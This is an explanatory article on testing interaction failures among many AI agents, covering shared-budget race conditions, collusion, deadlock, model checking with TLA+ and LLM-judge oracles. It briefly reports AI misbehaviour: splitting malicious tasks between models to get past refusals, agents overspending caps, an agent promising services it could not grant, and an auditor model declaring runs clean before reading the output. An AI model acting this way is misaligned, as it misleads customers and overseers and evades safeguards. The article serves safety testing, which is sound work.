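# Testing interaction patterns in deployments of many interacting AI agents

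## What is tested, and why single-agent tests miss it

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with software around it, that works towards a goal over many steps. At each step it plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and reads the result before planning again. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect what the others do or know, and together they can cause harm that none of them would cause alone. For example, they can block one another, overspend a shared budget, settle on high prices, or pass around a false message until all of them act on it. Testing for interaction patterns means looking for recurring combinations of agents' actions like these, ideally before they cause damage.

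*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link. The channel can be as simple as a message, or it can be a folder that both agents read and write. Refund agents that share a spending cap form a system in this sense even if they never message each other, and so do the pricing agents of rival shops that watch each other's prices. Ten instances of one agent, started from the same instructions, count as ten agents because each builds up its own context.

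In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues asked marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups what they were running and found that deliberately connected agents were still rare. The exceptions were coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel, and office assistants that serve different employees but work in the same documents, calendars and codebases. The office assistants are the more awkward case for a tester because nobody designed their interaction, so probably nobody wrote a test for it.

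### States, traces and properties

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company gives a team of agents a fixed pool of credits for an outside service, and the pool refills once a day. Each agent sensibly calls the service whenever that helps with its own job. Together they empty the pool long before the refill, and every job stalls, including those of agents that called sparingly.

Each agent is always in some local state, such as idle or waiting for an answer. The joint state is the state of every agent and every shared resource at one moment (agent A is waiting, agent B is idle, three credits remain). A trace is the recorded sequence of actions and messages in one run. The interaction pattern here is early heavy use followed by a general stall. Testing for it requires writing down a property, a precise statement about traces that a test can show to be true or false, such as "no call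 fails for lack of credits before the refill".

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define a system's behaviour as the whole set of its actions, and call behaviour emergent when it arises from interaction and nobody can deduce it from the individual components. A tester can mostly ignore whether the behaviour could be deduced, because a failed call appears in the trace whether or not anyone could have predicted the stall.

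### One operator or many

What a tester can see and change depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the least governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions and controls the medium they share. Its testers can read every log, copy the whole system into a sandbox, and rerun it with a different model or a delayed message. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, covers only deployments of this kind, as a foundation for the harder ones.

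Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into one marketplace or exchange with agreed rules. Each organisation can read its own logs but cannot inspect the others' agents or copy them into a sandbox. They can agree to test together in a shared environment. Otherwise, an organisation can build stand-ins for the others' agents, but its results are only as reliable as its guesses about how those agents are configured.

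Agents in an open environment have no common rules to rely on. An agent may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. Even counting the participants is hard. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

A deployment can move from one class to another without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a firm may have tested its customer-service agent as part of a closed system with human customers. Once a customer sends an agent to argue their case, the system is no longer closed. Reid and colleagues warn that firms will misclassify such deployments.

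### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A single-agent test holds everything outside the agent fixed. The tester writes the inputs, the agent responds, and the tester scores the response. In deployment, other agents write the inputs, and what they write depends partly on what this agent just did. The single-agent result covers only the inputs the tester thought of. Reid and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", after which a procurement agent orders material for 105,000 units at rush prices. The procurement agent ordered according to the forecast it received, which would have scored well in its own test.

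Some properties belong to the team as a whole. Whether the team stays within the pool, for example, depends on the agents' combined use, so inspecting one agent's calls isn't enough to check it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker case, a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues. The experimenters divided malicious tasks between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model with fewer safeguards. Individual models produced vulnerable code on request less than 3% of the time, but Claude 3 Opus combined with a jailbroken Llama 2 70B did so 43% of the time. These figures don't estimate what agents now do among themselves, because the models are long out of date and the experimenters divided the tasks. They do show that a low failure rate for each model on a task puts no useful limit on the rate for the pair.

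Single-agent testing is still useful. Barrak, in a study cited by Reid and colleagues, examined a pipeline of planner, executor and critic and found that a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. A better planner would probably have prevented more of those failures than any test of the interaction. In many current customer-service systems, only one agent is active at a time and it passes on the full context when it finishes, which leaves little room for interaction patterns. The case for testing the whole system is stronger when agents run at the same time, run for longer, and have more in common.

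### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' goals match. When cooperation is wanted and the agents share the same goals, a failure is called miscoordination. When cooperation is wanted but their goals partly diverge, the failure is called conflict, defined broadly as any outcome that could have been better for some agent without being worse for another. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as between sellers who should be competing.

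To illustrate miscoordination, they fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenarios, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%) because they did not clear a path. The experiment doesn't show how often current agents get in each other's way, since it used only 40 runs of an old model and the experimenters created the conflict on purpose. But the cause of the failures is clear. Either rule works when everyone follows it, so testing each model only with copies of itself would not have revealed the conflict.

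GovSim is a benchmark that tests for conflict by having groups of agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Piatti and colleagues ran 15 language models through it in 2024, and even the best kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. An agent that takes a large catch does well by its own measure, so a test of individual performance can reward behaviour that depletes the resource for the whole group.

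The best-known evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations that began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Assad and colleagues found in 2020 that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Reid and colleagues, citing the 2024 published version of the study, give roughly 36% for markets with two or three. These algorithms were not language models and had no channel for exchanging messages, so a tester would have had no messages to search for signs of collusion.

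Of the three modes, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that clashes with everyone else's. For the same reason, they hold that alignment, meaning that an agent acts on the wishes of the person or firm it serves, is not enough. Agents that faithfully serve different people or firms can still produce a disaster for all of them. They acknowledge that the three modes leave out failures that come from weakness rather than from anyone's goals. For example, a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent is primarily a security failure, though it may lead to any of the three.

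### A trillion joint states

The obvious remedy is to put the whole system through every situation it can get into. Arithmetic rules that out quickly. Suppose that each agent has only four local states: idle, reading, waiting and writing. Two agents then have 4 × 4 = 16 joint states, and ten have about a million. Twenty agents have

4^20 = 1,099,511,627,776

joint states, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that examined a million of them per second would need almost 13 days. For thirty agents it would need some 36,000 years. Computer scientists call this exponential growth state explosion.

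The count leaves out the shared resources and the order in which the agents act. A credit counter that runs from 0 to 100 multiplies the count by 101. If each of the twenty agents takes a single step, the steps can happen in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10^18, and the order may determine which agent gets the last credit.

The figure overstates the difficulty because many combinations can never occur (a lock that lets one agent write at a time removes every state with two writers), and many others differ only in which of several identical agents is doing what. It also leaves out much of the difficulty, because four local states are a drastic simplification of a language-model agent, whose next action can depend on anything in its context. Such agents also behave randomly. Reid and colleagues point out that two runs from exactly the same state can end differently, so testing a state once does not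 show everything that can happen from it.

### Two kinds of rarity

A harmful pattern can stay hidden because it needs unusual timing. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, and the agent checks that limit only once, at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. During the negotiation, the company notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent closes the deal above the new limit. The flaw is present in every run, but it does harm only when the limit changes between the check and the deal. If that happens once in 10,000 negotiations, a thousand ordinary test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it.

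Other patterns are rare because they need an unusual mix of agents or an unusual history. The driving failure occurred when agents following two different conventions shared a road. An unusual history caused a failure in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. Four agents spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up, after another had saved an empty file under the list's name.

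More runs of the same set-up help find failures that depend on unlucky timing, and a tester who controls the order of events can do better still by deliberately lowering the limit at the worst moment. More runs don't help if the set-up lacks something the failure requires. A thousand runs with twenty copies of one model, each starting from an empty memory, cannot produce a clash between two different models or an error left over from last month. Trying every mix of models is also difficult. Three models can fill twenty positions in 231 ways if only the number of each model matters, and in 3^20 ways, about 3.5 billion, if it also matters which model is in which position.

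### The order of work

No single method copes with all of this, so it makes sense to start with exact methods that need few resources and move towards realistic ones that need more. The tester first states the pattern as a property, because without one nobody can tell whether a test has failed. The tester then builds a small formal model of the interaction and has a program search every state the model can reach, a technique called model checking. If the search finishes, it either proves that the model never breaks the property or produces a counterexample, a trace in which the model breaks it. The proof covers only the model, so if the modeller forgot that the purchasing agent checks its limit only once, the proof does not rule out the overspend.

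The next method, simulation with the real agents, estimates how often a failure occurs for the particular mix of agents and conditions simulated. A thousand runs give a decent estimate for a failure that occurs 5% of the time, but almost no information about one that occurs once in 10,000. To find such rare failures, the tester has to steer the search towards them. This can produce a trace of the failure and, if the tester corrects for the steering, an estimate of how often it would occur in unsteered runs.

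Live testing comes last, with exposure growing in stages, as Reid and colleagues recommended in 2025. It typically produces one demonstrated failure, which is enough to refute a claim that the deployment never breaks the property. A month without failures doesn't prove that claim. An operator who governs every agent can take all of these steps. A company in an open environment has to guess how other parties' agents behave in both the model and the simulation, and encounters the real ones only in live testing.

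## Stating harmful patterns so that a test can detect them

A worry such as "the refund agents might overspend" is too vague for a program to check because it doesn't specify which payments count, over what period, or which records would show the overspend. To make it testable, the tester lists the interactions, asks how each could go wrong, writes a criterion for failure, and names the evidence needed to decide whether a run failed.

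### Listing what could go wrong

Stating the harmful patterns is what safety engineers call hazard analysis. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues separate identifying what failures could happen from analysing what a tester can measure about their likelihood and impact. They suggest following one plausible job from start to finish and marking each point where one agent depends on another.

In a hypothetical shop, three refund agents serve the same customers and may together credit each customer at most $200 a day. The agents exchange no messages and interact only through a shared ledger. Each agent reads the customer's total for the day from the ledger and issues a $100 credit if the new total would stay within the cap. The tester can therefore ask what would happen if that total were missing, wrong or out of date. An out-of-date total looks dangerous because another agent may issue a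 credit between the time the first agent reads the ledger and the time it acts.

A checklist helps with larger deployments, which have far more links. In 2026, Reid and colleagues published a table that connects conditions of a deployment to the failures they make more likely. One condition is several agents running on the same model. They cite Kim and colleagues, who evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If three agents vote on each refund, the list of harmful patterns should include "all three approve the same fraudulent claim".

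*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan et al., 2026) describes SafeAudit, a tool that automates this kind of listing for single agents. It has a language model write realistic sequences of tool calls and then consider how each could become unsafe. For example, the agent might look up the wrong record, act on a stale value, or fail to check that its action took effect. The same questions work for several agents, where a value is often stale because of another agent's action.

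Some harms don't show up in any one job. Darius and colleagues looked for these by writing scenarios, such as one where trading agents on an electricity grid start to move as a herd and one where welfare agents gradually develop an implicit social score for citizens. Scenarios add to the list of possible harms, but a description like "implicit social scoring" is still far from a statement that a program can check.

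*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) derives thirteen interaction risks in company workflows from two questions: what are the agents doing together, and what has to stay true while they do it? When several agents make small payments, the total has to stay within their shared limit. When one agent summarises for another, the summary has to keep the meaning, so "probably acceptable if X and Y" must not become "Legal approved". When three departments confirm a claim, their confirmations have to be independent, which they are not if all three cite the same dashboard. Another of the risks is that agents work from different versions of one record at the same time, as in the refund example.

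### How the refund agents break their cap

If the agents act one after another, they are safe. Agent A reads $0 and issues $100, agent B reads $100 and issues $100, and agent C reads $200 and refuses. The cap fails whenever the last agent reads the total before the second credit goes out:

| Step | Event | Total credited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads $0 | $0 |
| 2 | A issues $100 | $100 |
| 3 | B reads $100 | $100 |
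| 4 | C reads $100 | $100 |
| 5 | B issues $100 | $200 |
| 6 | C issues $100 | $300 |

Every agent followed its instructions. C's check was correct at step 4, but B's credit at step 5 made it out of date. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which operation happens first. A test of C alone would pass, since nothing else would change the ledger between C's reading and C's credit.

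### Safety and liveness

A safety property says that something bad never happens. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens. Temporal logic is a notation for such statements about the order of events. It writes G for "at every moment from now on" and F for "at some moment from now on". The safety property for the refund agents is

G (total ≤ 200)

or, read aloud, "at every moment, the total credited to this customer today is at most $200". A liveness property for the same agents is

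G (request → F decision)

which reads "whenever the customer requests a refund, an agent eventually grants or refuses it".

The two need different evidence. Step 6 in the table refutes the safety property, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. No recording of finite length can refute the liveness property in the same way, because the decision might still come after the recording stops. Testers usually get round this by adding a deadline. "An agent decides within ten minutes" is a safety property, and a trace that runs past ten minutes without a decision breaks it. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, instead evaluate every formula on the finite trace as it stands. A request still open at the end then counts as a failure, so the result can depend on when the tester stopped recording. (They call any requirement of this kind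 a safety property, which is wider than the usual meaning.)

A tester needs both kinds, since agents that refuse every refund would satisfy the cap. Ma and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they repaired a workflow that had produced false reports about the cause of an outage. They added a check that required evidence before a report could go out. This stopped the false reports, but audits found operational failures in 8 of 20 runs, including cases where the check had blocked well-supported reports. With a revised check, all 20 reports went out and none were false.

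The property should also describe the outcome rather than one route to it. "No agent issues more than $100 at a time" is true throughout the table above, so a test of it would find no violation. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

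Writing the formula can introduce errors. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. This is one benchmark, and temporal logic is a different notation, but the result is a good reason to check a generated formula against traces with known answers. Here, the trace in the table above should fail and the one-after-another run should pass. If the formula were mistranslated as "no single credit exceeds $200", both would pass, which would reveal the error.

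### Showing that the interaction was to blame

A ledger total of $300 proves that the cap failed, but not that an interaction caused the failure, since one faulty agent could have issued $300 on its own. Ma and colleagues therefore count a failure as an interaction failure only if the tester identifies where the agents interacted, shows how that interaction contributed, shows that the property failed at the end, and cites the recorded steps that connect these.

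In the refund example, the agents interacted through the shared ledger. B's credit made C's reading out of date, and the total ended above $200. Steps 4, 5 and 6 are the evidence, but only if the log records readings as well as credits. With credits alone, the tester could see the breach but not tell a race condition from an agent that read $200 and paid anyway. When such evidence is missing, Ma and colleagues leave the case unassessed rather than counting it as a run without failure.

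They built five small simulated workflows, each aimed at one risk, and ran each with ten language models from a pool spanning seven vendors.

| Workflow | Property | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer compensation | Credits to one customer stay within $40 a quarter | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Outage review | The official cause agrees with the logs | 45 of 120 (38%) when a powerful vice-president had named a false cause |
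| Discount approval | The customer's email states the approval status correctly | 38 of 150 (25%) |
| Delegated lookup | Restricted data does not reach an employee without permission | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Contract review | The contract goes to the one reviewer who can read company policy | 149 of 240 (62%) |

The workflows were designed to bring the failures out, so these rates shouldn't be read as estimates for real companies. In the compensation workflow, a simulated customer asks one agent after another for money without mentioning earlier payments. Satisfaction scores rise when an agent pays. The cap appears only in a handbook that agents have to search for, and no software enforces it. All ten models broke the cap at least once, which shows that the failure isn't peculiar to one model.

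The compensation workflow resembles the refund example, but its agents mostly failed for another reason. They handled the customer one after another, so there was no race. In 47 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap, several agents broke it together through payments each small enough for one agent to approve alone. In 69% of the 48 runs, the agent that crossed the cap could already see the earlier total, but only one of those agents explicitly acknowledged the cap. In one run, the billing agent read a total of $40 and paid $10 more, and the next agent read $50 and paid $15. A check on the ledger catches both kinds of failure, but a formal model in which every agent obeys the cap it has read would find only the race.

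The result also depends on where the tester measures. In the discount workflow, 96 runs contained a misstatement at some handoff, and later agents stopped 60 of them before they reached the customer. Checking only the final email would miss those 60, but counting every misstatement would greatly exaggerate the harm to customers. Ma and colleagues separately record the intermediate breakdown, the interception, the final harm and whether the job got done.

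### Three kinds of oracle

An oracle is the procedure that decides whether a trace breaks a property. For the refund cap, it can be a few lines of code that add up the day's credits. An exact check like this gives the same answer every time and makes no mistakes about the records it reads, but it gives wrong answers when the records or the rule are incomplete. If an agent can also send a $100 voucher that never enters the ledger, the code will pass a customer who received $300.

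The delegated-lookup workflow shows how large such gaps can be. An assistant queries a specialist with access to confidential records, then passes the answer to an employee who is allowed to see only part of them. Ma and colleagues planted unique codes in the restricted fields and scored the same 90 runs in three ways. A search for the exact codes found 32 disclosures. A language-model judge found 70, including all 32. Most of the additional 38 were paraphrases, such as a confidential forecast reported as "18% unfavorable variance". A list of telltale phrases, written in advance, found 64 of the judge's 70 and flagged none of the other 20 runs. This comparison treats the judge's verdicts as correct, so it can't reveal the judge's own mistakes.

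Some patterns leave no single wrong record for an exact check to find. Each price in a cartel may look ordinary, and what gives the cartel away is that prices stay above the level that competition would produce. A tester can express this as a number calculated across agents and over time:

(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The result is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers together charge what a monopolist would. With a competitive price of $10 and a monopoly price of $16, an average price of $13 gives 0.5. If rising costs have since raised those benchmarks to $12 and $17, the same $13 gives only 0.2, so a tester with old cost data would raise a false alarm. In the collusion experiments, the experimenters can calculate both benchmarks because they set the costs and demand in their simulated markets, but testers in a live market have to estimate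 them.

A statistical oracle can also compare how one agent treats different partners. One of the thirteen risks is that two agents approve each other's requests too readily. The evidence for this is that each agent is more lenient with the other's requests than with comparable requests from third parties. An agent that is lenient with everyone is a different problem. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about two pairs even if none were colluding. The tester can measure the false-alarm rate by running the test on agents that have no way to coordinate, and the share of missed cases by running it on agents scripted to collude.

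The third kind of oracle, a language model acting as judge, can interpret meaning, such as whether an email implies that a discount has been approved. A sum over a ledger can't do this. Reid and colleagues warn that judges hallucinate, carry biases and are swayed by confident rhetoric. One safeguard is to make the judge quote the passage it relies on and have a program confirm that the quotation appears in the source. In the contract-review workflow, this check cancelled 54 credits for spotting defects because the quoted evidence did not match the source. The check can't show whether a matching quotation supports the verdict.

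A judge that is usually right can still give very misleading results when failures are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of failures and passes 95% of good runs, and 1% of 10,000 runs contain a failure. It flags 95 of the 100 failures, but also 495 of the 9,900 good runs. Only about one in six flagged runs contains a failure, and the measured failure rate is 5.9% when the true rate is 1%.

Reid and colleagues recommend calibrating the judge by having people label a representative sample of runs and comparing their labels with the judge's. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed, because checking only the runs it flagged would not reveal the failures it missed. If failures are rare, a random sample may contain very few, so the tester should add runs with planted failures. Reid and colleagues would repeat the calibration after any meaningful change to the tasks, the connections between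 agents, the agents' models or the judge.

### Patterns that nobody listed

All of these oracles look for something the tester has already described. One way to look for other problems is to give a reviewer the whole trace and the company's rules, without a list of suspected problems. Ma and colleagues gave a language-model auditor 100 recorded runs in this form. The failure that the workflow was designed to produce had occurred in 44 of them, and the auditor reported a problem in all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56.

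Many of those 33 appear to be real failures of other kinds. In one compensation run that stayed within the cap, an agent closed a ticket by promising a price freeze and priority support, although it had no tool for granting either. The next agent told the customer that the priority support was in place. A second language model reviewed the findings on these runs case by case and judged all of them supported. However, the reviewer came from the same company as the auditor, and people checked only a handful of the cases in detail, which weakens this evidence.

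A clean report from such an auditor means little unless the auditor has also been tested on planted failures. Given the same instructions, Grok 4.20 flagged only 18 of the 44 planted failures. Its logs show that it issued commands to inspect the trace, then declared the run clean before the output arrived. Ma and colleagues also required each finding to point to specific steps in the trace. A program could trace the evidence for 80 of the main auditor's 81 findings in this format, but for only 42 of 87 when the same model wrote free text. Traceable evidence lets a person check a finding quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that the finding is correct.

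Anomaly detection needs fewer resources and can run all the time. Reid and colleagues describe checks at each handoff, using either fixed rules on format and range or a separate model that flags implausible outputs. These checks would probably have caught the forecasting agent that turned 10.5K units into 105K. But anomaly detection can flag unusual events that are harmless, such as a holiday rush of legitimate refunds. It can also miss harm that happens often. If the refund race happens every busy afternoon, a detector that learns from past totals will come to treat $300 as normal. An alarm is best treated as a reason for the tester to read the trace and decide whether to write a new property.

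Nobody can say when the list is complete, because the number of possible unsafe scenarios has no limit. Chen and colleagues found a way to measure how much an existing test suite misses. They condensed each of three single-agent benchmarks into a short set of safety rules, gave those rules to the agent, and then ran it on new cases generated by a tool. More than 20% of these cases still ended unsafely, exposing problems that the benchmark's rules did not cover. The share kept growing as the tool generated more cases. Most of the agents in the main comparison ran on small, older models, and a language model did the scoring, so the 20% figure may not hold for current agents.

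An exhaustive search does not close this gap, because it checks every state only for the violation it was given. After the compensation experiment, Ma and colleagues moved the cap check to the point of payment, and no total exceeded $40 in 20 new runs. The open-ended audit still found that finance would repeatedly reject a request and another agent would then pay it under its own approval limit. A complete search of the repaired workflow for totals above $40 would have found nothing, since these payments stayed within the cap. A search can find them only after someone writes a second property, "no agent pays a request that finance has rejected".

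## Checking every possible interaction with a model checker

A model checker will find an unlucky order of events that a thousand ordinary runs could easily miss, provided that the order is possible in the formal model it searches.

### The search

A formal model consists of an initial state and a set of transitions, or steps from one state to the next. In a model of the three refund agents, each agent reads the customer's total in one step, and in the next it issues a $100 credit if the cap allows one, or declines. The joint state records the ledger total and, for each agent, what it has read and whether it has finished. The model leaves out everything else, including what the agents write to the customer.

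Only one agent moves at a time. When several could move next, the checker explores each possibility, because the model contains no information about which agent is faster. The search goes as follows:

1. Put the initial state in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and work out every state that is one step away.
3. Check the property in each of these states, and stop if one breaks it.
4. Discard the states that the search has already seen. Add the others to the queue, with a note of the step that led to each.
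5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

This is a breadth-first search. It covers every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on, so the first violation it finds has the shortest possible trace. The refund model is small enough to count by hand:

| Steps taken so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct joint states | 1 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 15 | 9 | 4 |

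That makes 51 states in all. After six steps every agent has finished, and there are four ways for things to stand. In three of them, one agent has declined and the total is $200. In the fourth, all three have issued a credit and the total is $300, which breaks the property G (total ≤ 200). The checker then follows its notes back to the initial state and prints the path as a counterexample, such as this one:

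| Step | Event | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | idle | idle | idle | $0 |
| 1 | A reads | has read $0 | idle | idle | $0 |
| 2 | B reads | has read $0 | has read $0 | idle | $0 |
| 3 | C reads | has read $0 | has read $0 | has read $0 | $0 |
| 4 | A issues | done | has read $0 | has read $0 | $100 |
| 5 | B issues | done | done | has read $0 | $200 |
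| 6 | C issues | done | done | done | $300 |

### Ninety orderings

Many other orderings lead to the same bad state. The six steps can come in any order as long as each agent reads before it acts, which gives

6! / (2! × 2! × 2!) = 90

orderings. An agent declines only if it reads $200, and the total reaches $200 only after two credits. The cap therefore holds only if two agents have finished before the third one reads. There are three choices for the third agent, and the four steps of the other two can interleave in six ways, so 3 × 6 = 18 orderings are safe. The other 72, in which the last read comes before the second credit, all break the cap.

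The checker examined only 51 states to cover 90 orderings because different orderings pass through the same states. In larger models, merging equivalent orderings saves far more work.

The cap fails in 72 of the 90 possible orderings, but this doesn't mean it fails 80% of the time, because the orderings need not be equally likely. If a scheduler picks at random which unfinished agent moves next, for example, the cap breaks in about 61% of runs, because each safe ordering is more likely than most of the unsafe ones. In a shop where the same customer's requests arrive hours apart, the failure might almost never occur. Language models make it more likely than ordinary software would. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for agents, notes that a model's thinking time is typically orders of magnitude longer than the tool action that follows, and other agents can change the ledger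 in the meantime. The formal model contains no durations, so estimating the real frequency requires simulation.

### Repairing the race with a lock

A lock is a marker that only one agent can hold at a time. If each agent must take the ledger's lock before it reads and release it only after it has issued a credit or declined, the agents can only go one after another, in 3! = 6 possible orders. The model has 22 reachable states if taking the lock counts as part of the read and releasing it counts as part of the final step. None of these states has a total above $200, so the completed search proves that the cap holds in the model.

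The lock has to cover both reading the ledger and issuing the credit. If agents lock the ledger only while they issue a credit, all 72 bad orderings remain possible, because each agent still decides from an old reading. A model checker would immediately find a counterexample to this partial fix, but a few test runs might well pass.

Locking has drawbacks too. Other agents have to wait while the agent holding the lock works, and *CoAgent* (2026), which proposes an alternative to conventional locking, notes that agents may run for hours or days. Locks can also cause deadlock. For example, if issuing a refund also requires a lock on the customer's record, agent A may lock the ledger and wait for the record while agent B locks the record and waits for the ledger. A model checker recognises deadlock as a state in which some agents have not finished but no step is possible.

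Real agents do deadlock. *DPBench* (2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers, a classic problem in which each person at a table needs two forks and shares one with each neighbour. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs under the default protocol and in none when the agents had three rounds of messages before committing to an action. The model and task were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the protocol.

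### Representing a language model

The refund model assumes that an agent never issues a credit when the total it has read rules one out. A language model might do so anyway, and nobody can run it on every context it could see. Modellers usually handle this by treating the agent's decision as an unpredictable choice. They list the actions the agent might take at each point, and the checker explores all of them. If a reviewer may either approve a document or ask for changes, the checker follows both branches, combined with everything the other agents could be doing at that point. It explores every listed branch, even one that the real model would take only once in a million runs.

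If a refund agent may issue a credit regardless of the total it has read, the lock no longer protects the cap. A and B can each issue a credit, and then C can read a total of $200 and issue another anyway. Something similar happened in the compensation experiment described earlier, where many agents could see the earlier payments and still paid. The cap holds for every ordering and every choice, with or without the lock, if the ledger itself rejects any credit that would take the total above $200, checking the total and adding the credit in a single step.

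How useful the proof is therefore depends largely on the list of choices. If the list is too short, the proof covers only agents that follow instructions more closely than the real ones do. If it is very long, the checker returns counterexamples that no real agent would produce, although each still points to a rule that only the prompt enforces. Testers can also learn the choices from logs, but logs show only what agents have done so far.

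### TraceFix: from a task description to a checked protocol

Few teams running agents have the expertise to write such models. In *TraceFix* (May 2026), Xia, Li and colleagues had a language model write them. They used TLA+, an established language for describing concurrent systems; its model checker, TLC; and PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary program code and is automatically translated into TLA+.

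Their pipeline starts from a plain-language description of a task. Claude Opus 4.6 first lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels on which one agent may send messages to another, with a fixed set of labels for the messages. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, with an explicit either/or wherever an agent has a decision to make. TLC searches the result for four kinds of fault:

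- two agents hold the same lock
- the agents are deadlocked
- an agent has finished but still holds a lock
- all agents have finished but a message is still waiting in a channel

If TLC finds a fault, Claude receives the counterexample and edits the agents' steps, and the search starts again.

Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks for this pipeline, most with three to seven agents, in settings such as software development, medical consultation and semiconductor manufacturing. Claude's first protocol passed in 30 of the 48 tasks (62.5%), including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The rest passed after one to four repairs. Every final search took less than a minute.

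The largest search involved seven agents producing a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. They shared six locks and 17 channels. TLC found a deadlock with a 97-step counterexample. The data analyst had answered one request from each researcher and finished. The reviewer then asked one researcher for revisions, and the researcher sent the analyst a new request that nobody would answer. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. After two repairs, the analyst and the reviewer kept track of which researchers were done instead of stopping after a fixed number of messages. TLC then searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

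Of the 29 repairs across all tasks, 20 fixed deadlocks. Six of these deadlocks happened because a central agent finished while others still needed it, and another seven because an agent committed to waiting for one message before it was clear which message would arrive. All nine tasks that used only locks passed the first time, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known pattern that a language model can reproduce. A tester short of time should therefore look first at retries and revision loops, where an agent can receive a message after it expected to be finished.

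### Why verified protocols still failed

Xia and colleagues tested whether verification helps real agents on 15 tasks, each with one protocol that had failed the check and one that had passed. They put the steps of each protocol into the agents' prompts and ran the agents 270 times, keeping everything else the same. The share of runs ending in deadlock or livelock (where agents keep acting but get nowhere) fell from 31.1% with the unverified protocols to 14.1% with the verified ones. Average completion of the task's objectives rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The gap was widest when they injected faults such as failing tools, which make agents retry, and most of the design errors were in the retry steps.

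Verification removed more than half of these failures, but about one run in seven still got stuck on a protocol that the checker had passed. Xia and colleagues mainly blame agents that took the steps in the wrong order. The agents had the verified steps in their prompts, but no software made them follow the sequence. A monitor only rejected messages on undeclared channels and kept two agents from holding the same lock. An agent that took two permitted locks in the wrong order would pass the monitor and could still cause a deadlock.

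There are two other possible reasons. The first is that the measured rate includes livelock, which TLC did not check for. Xia and colleagues deliberately left out properties such as "the task eventually finishes", because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a document, and requiring an end would rule out correct protocols. The protocol itself could therefore allow some of the remaining failures. The second is that some searches ran out of time, and Claude fixed this by simplifying the branches and retries in the model, so TLC verified a simpler protocol than the task needed. The benefit of verification was mixed in those tasks.

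A counterexample gives little information about how often a failure will occur. In one of the 15 tasks, a software project, the unverified protocol allowed a developer to hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a testing agent to hold the build server while waiting for the repository. TLC proved that this deadlock was reachable, yet none of nine real runs got stuck. With two injected faults, however, the unverified protocol completed 70.8% of the objectives, compared with 100% for the repaired version.

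### Checking stale readings

TraceFix checks that agents don't block each other, but it would not notice the refund race unless someone added the cap as a property. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a paper from June, concentrates on failures of this kind. Khan models each operation as a read, a period in which the language model generates its response, and a write. A stale generation occurs when another agent changes a value between the read and the write:

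my read < the other agent's write < my write

and the value I read differs from the value the other agent wrote. In the refund example, C reads $0, B's credit takes the total to $200, and C then issues its own credit. With only two agents and one shared value, TLC found a counterexample of five states. It also showed that the anomaly can occur even if every agent reads the correct, current value, as the refund agents do.

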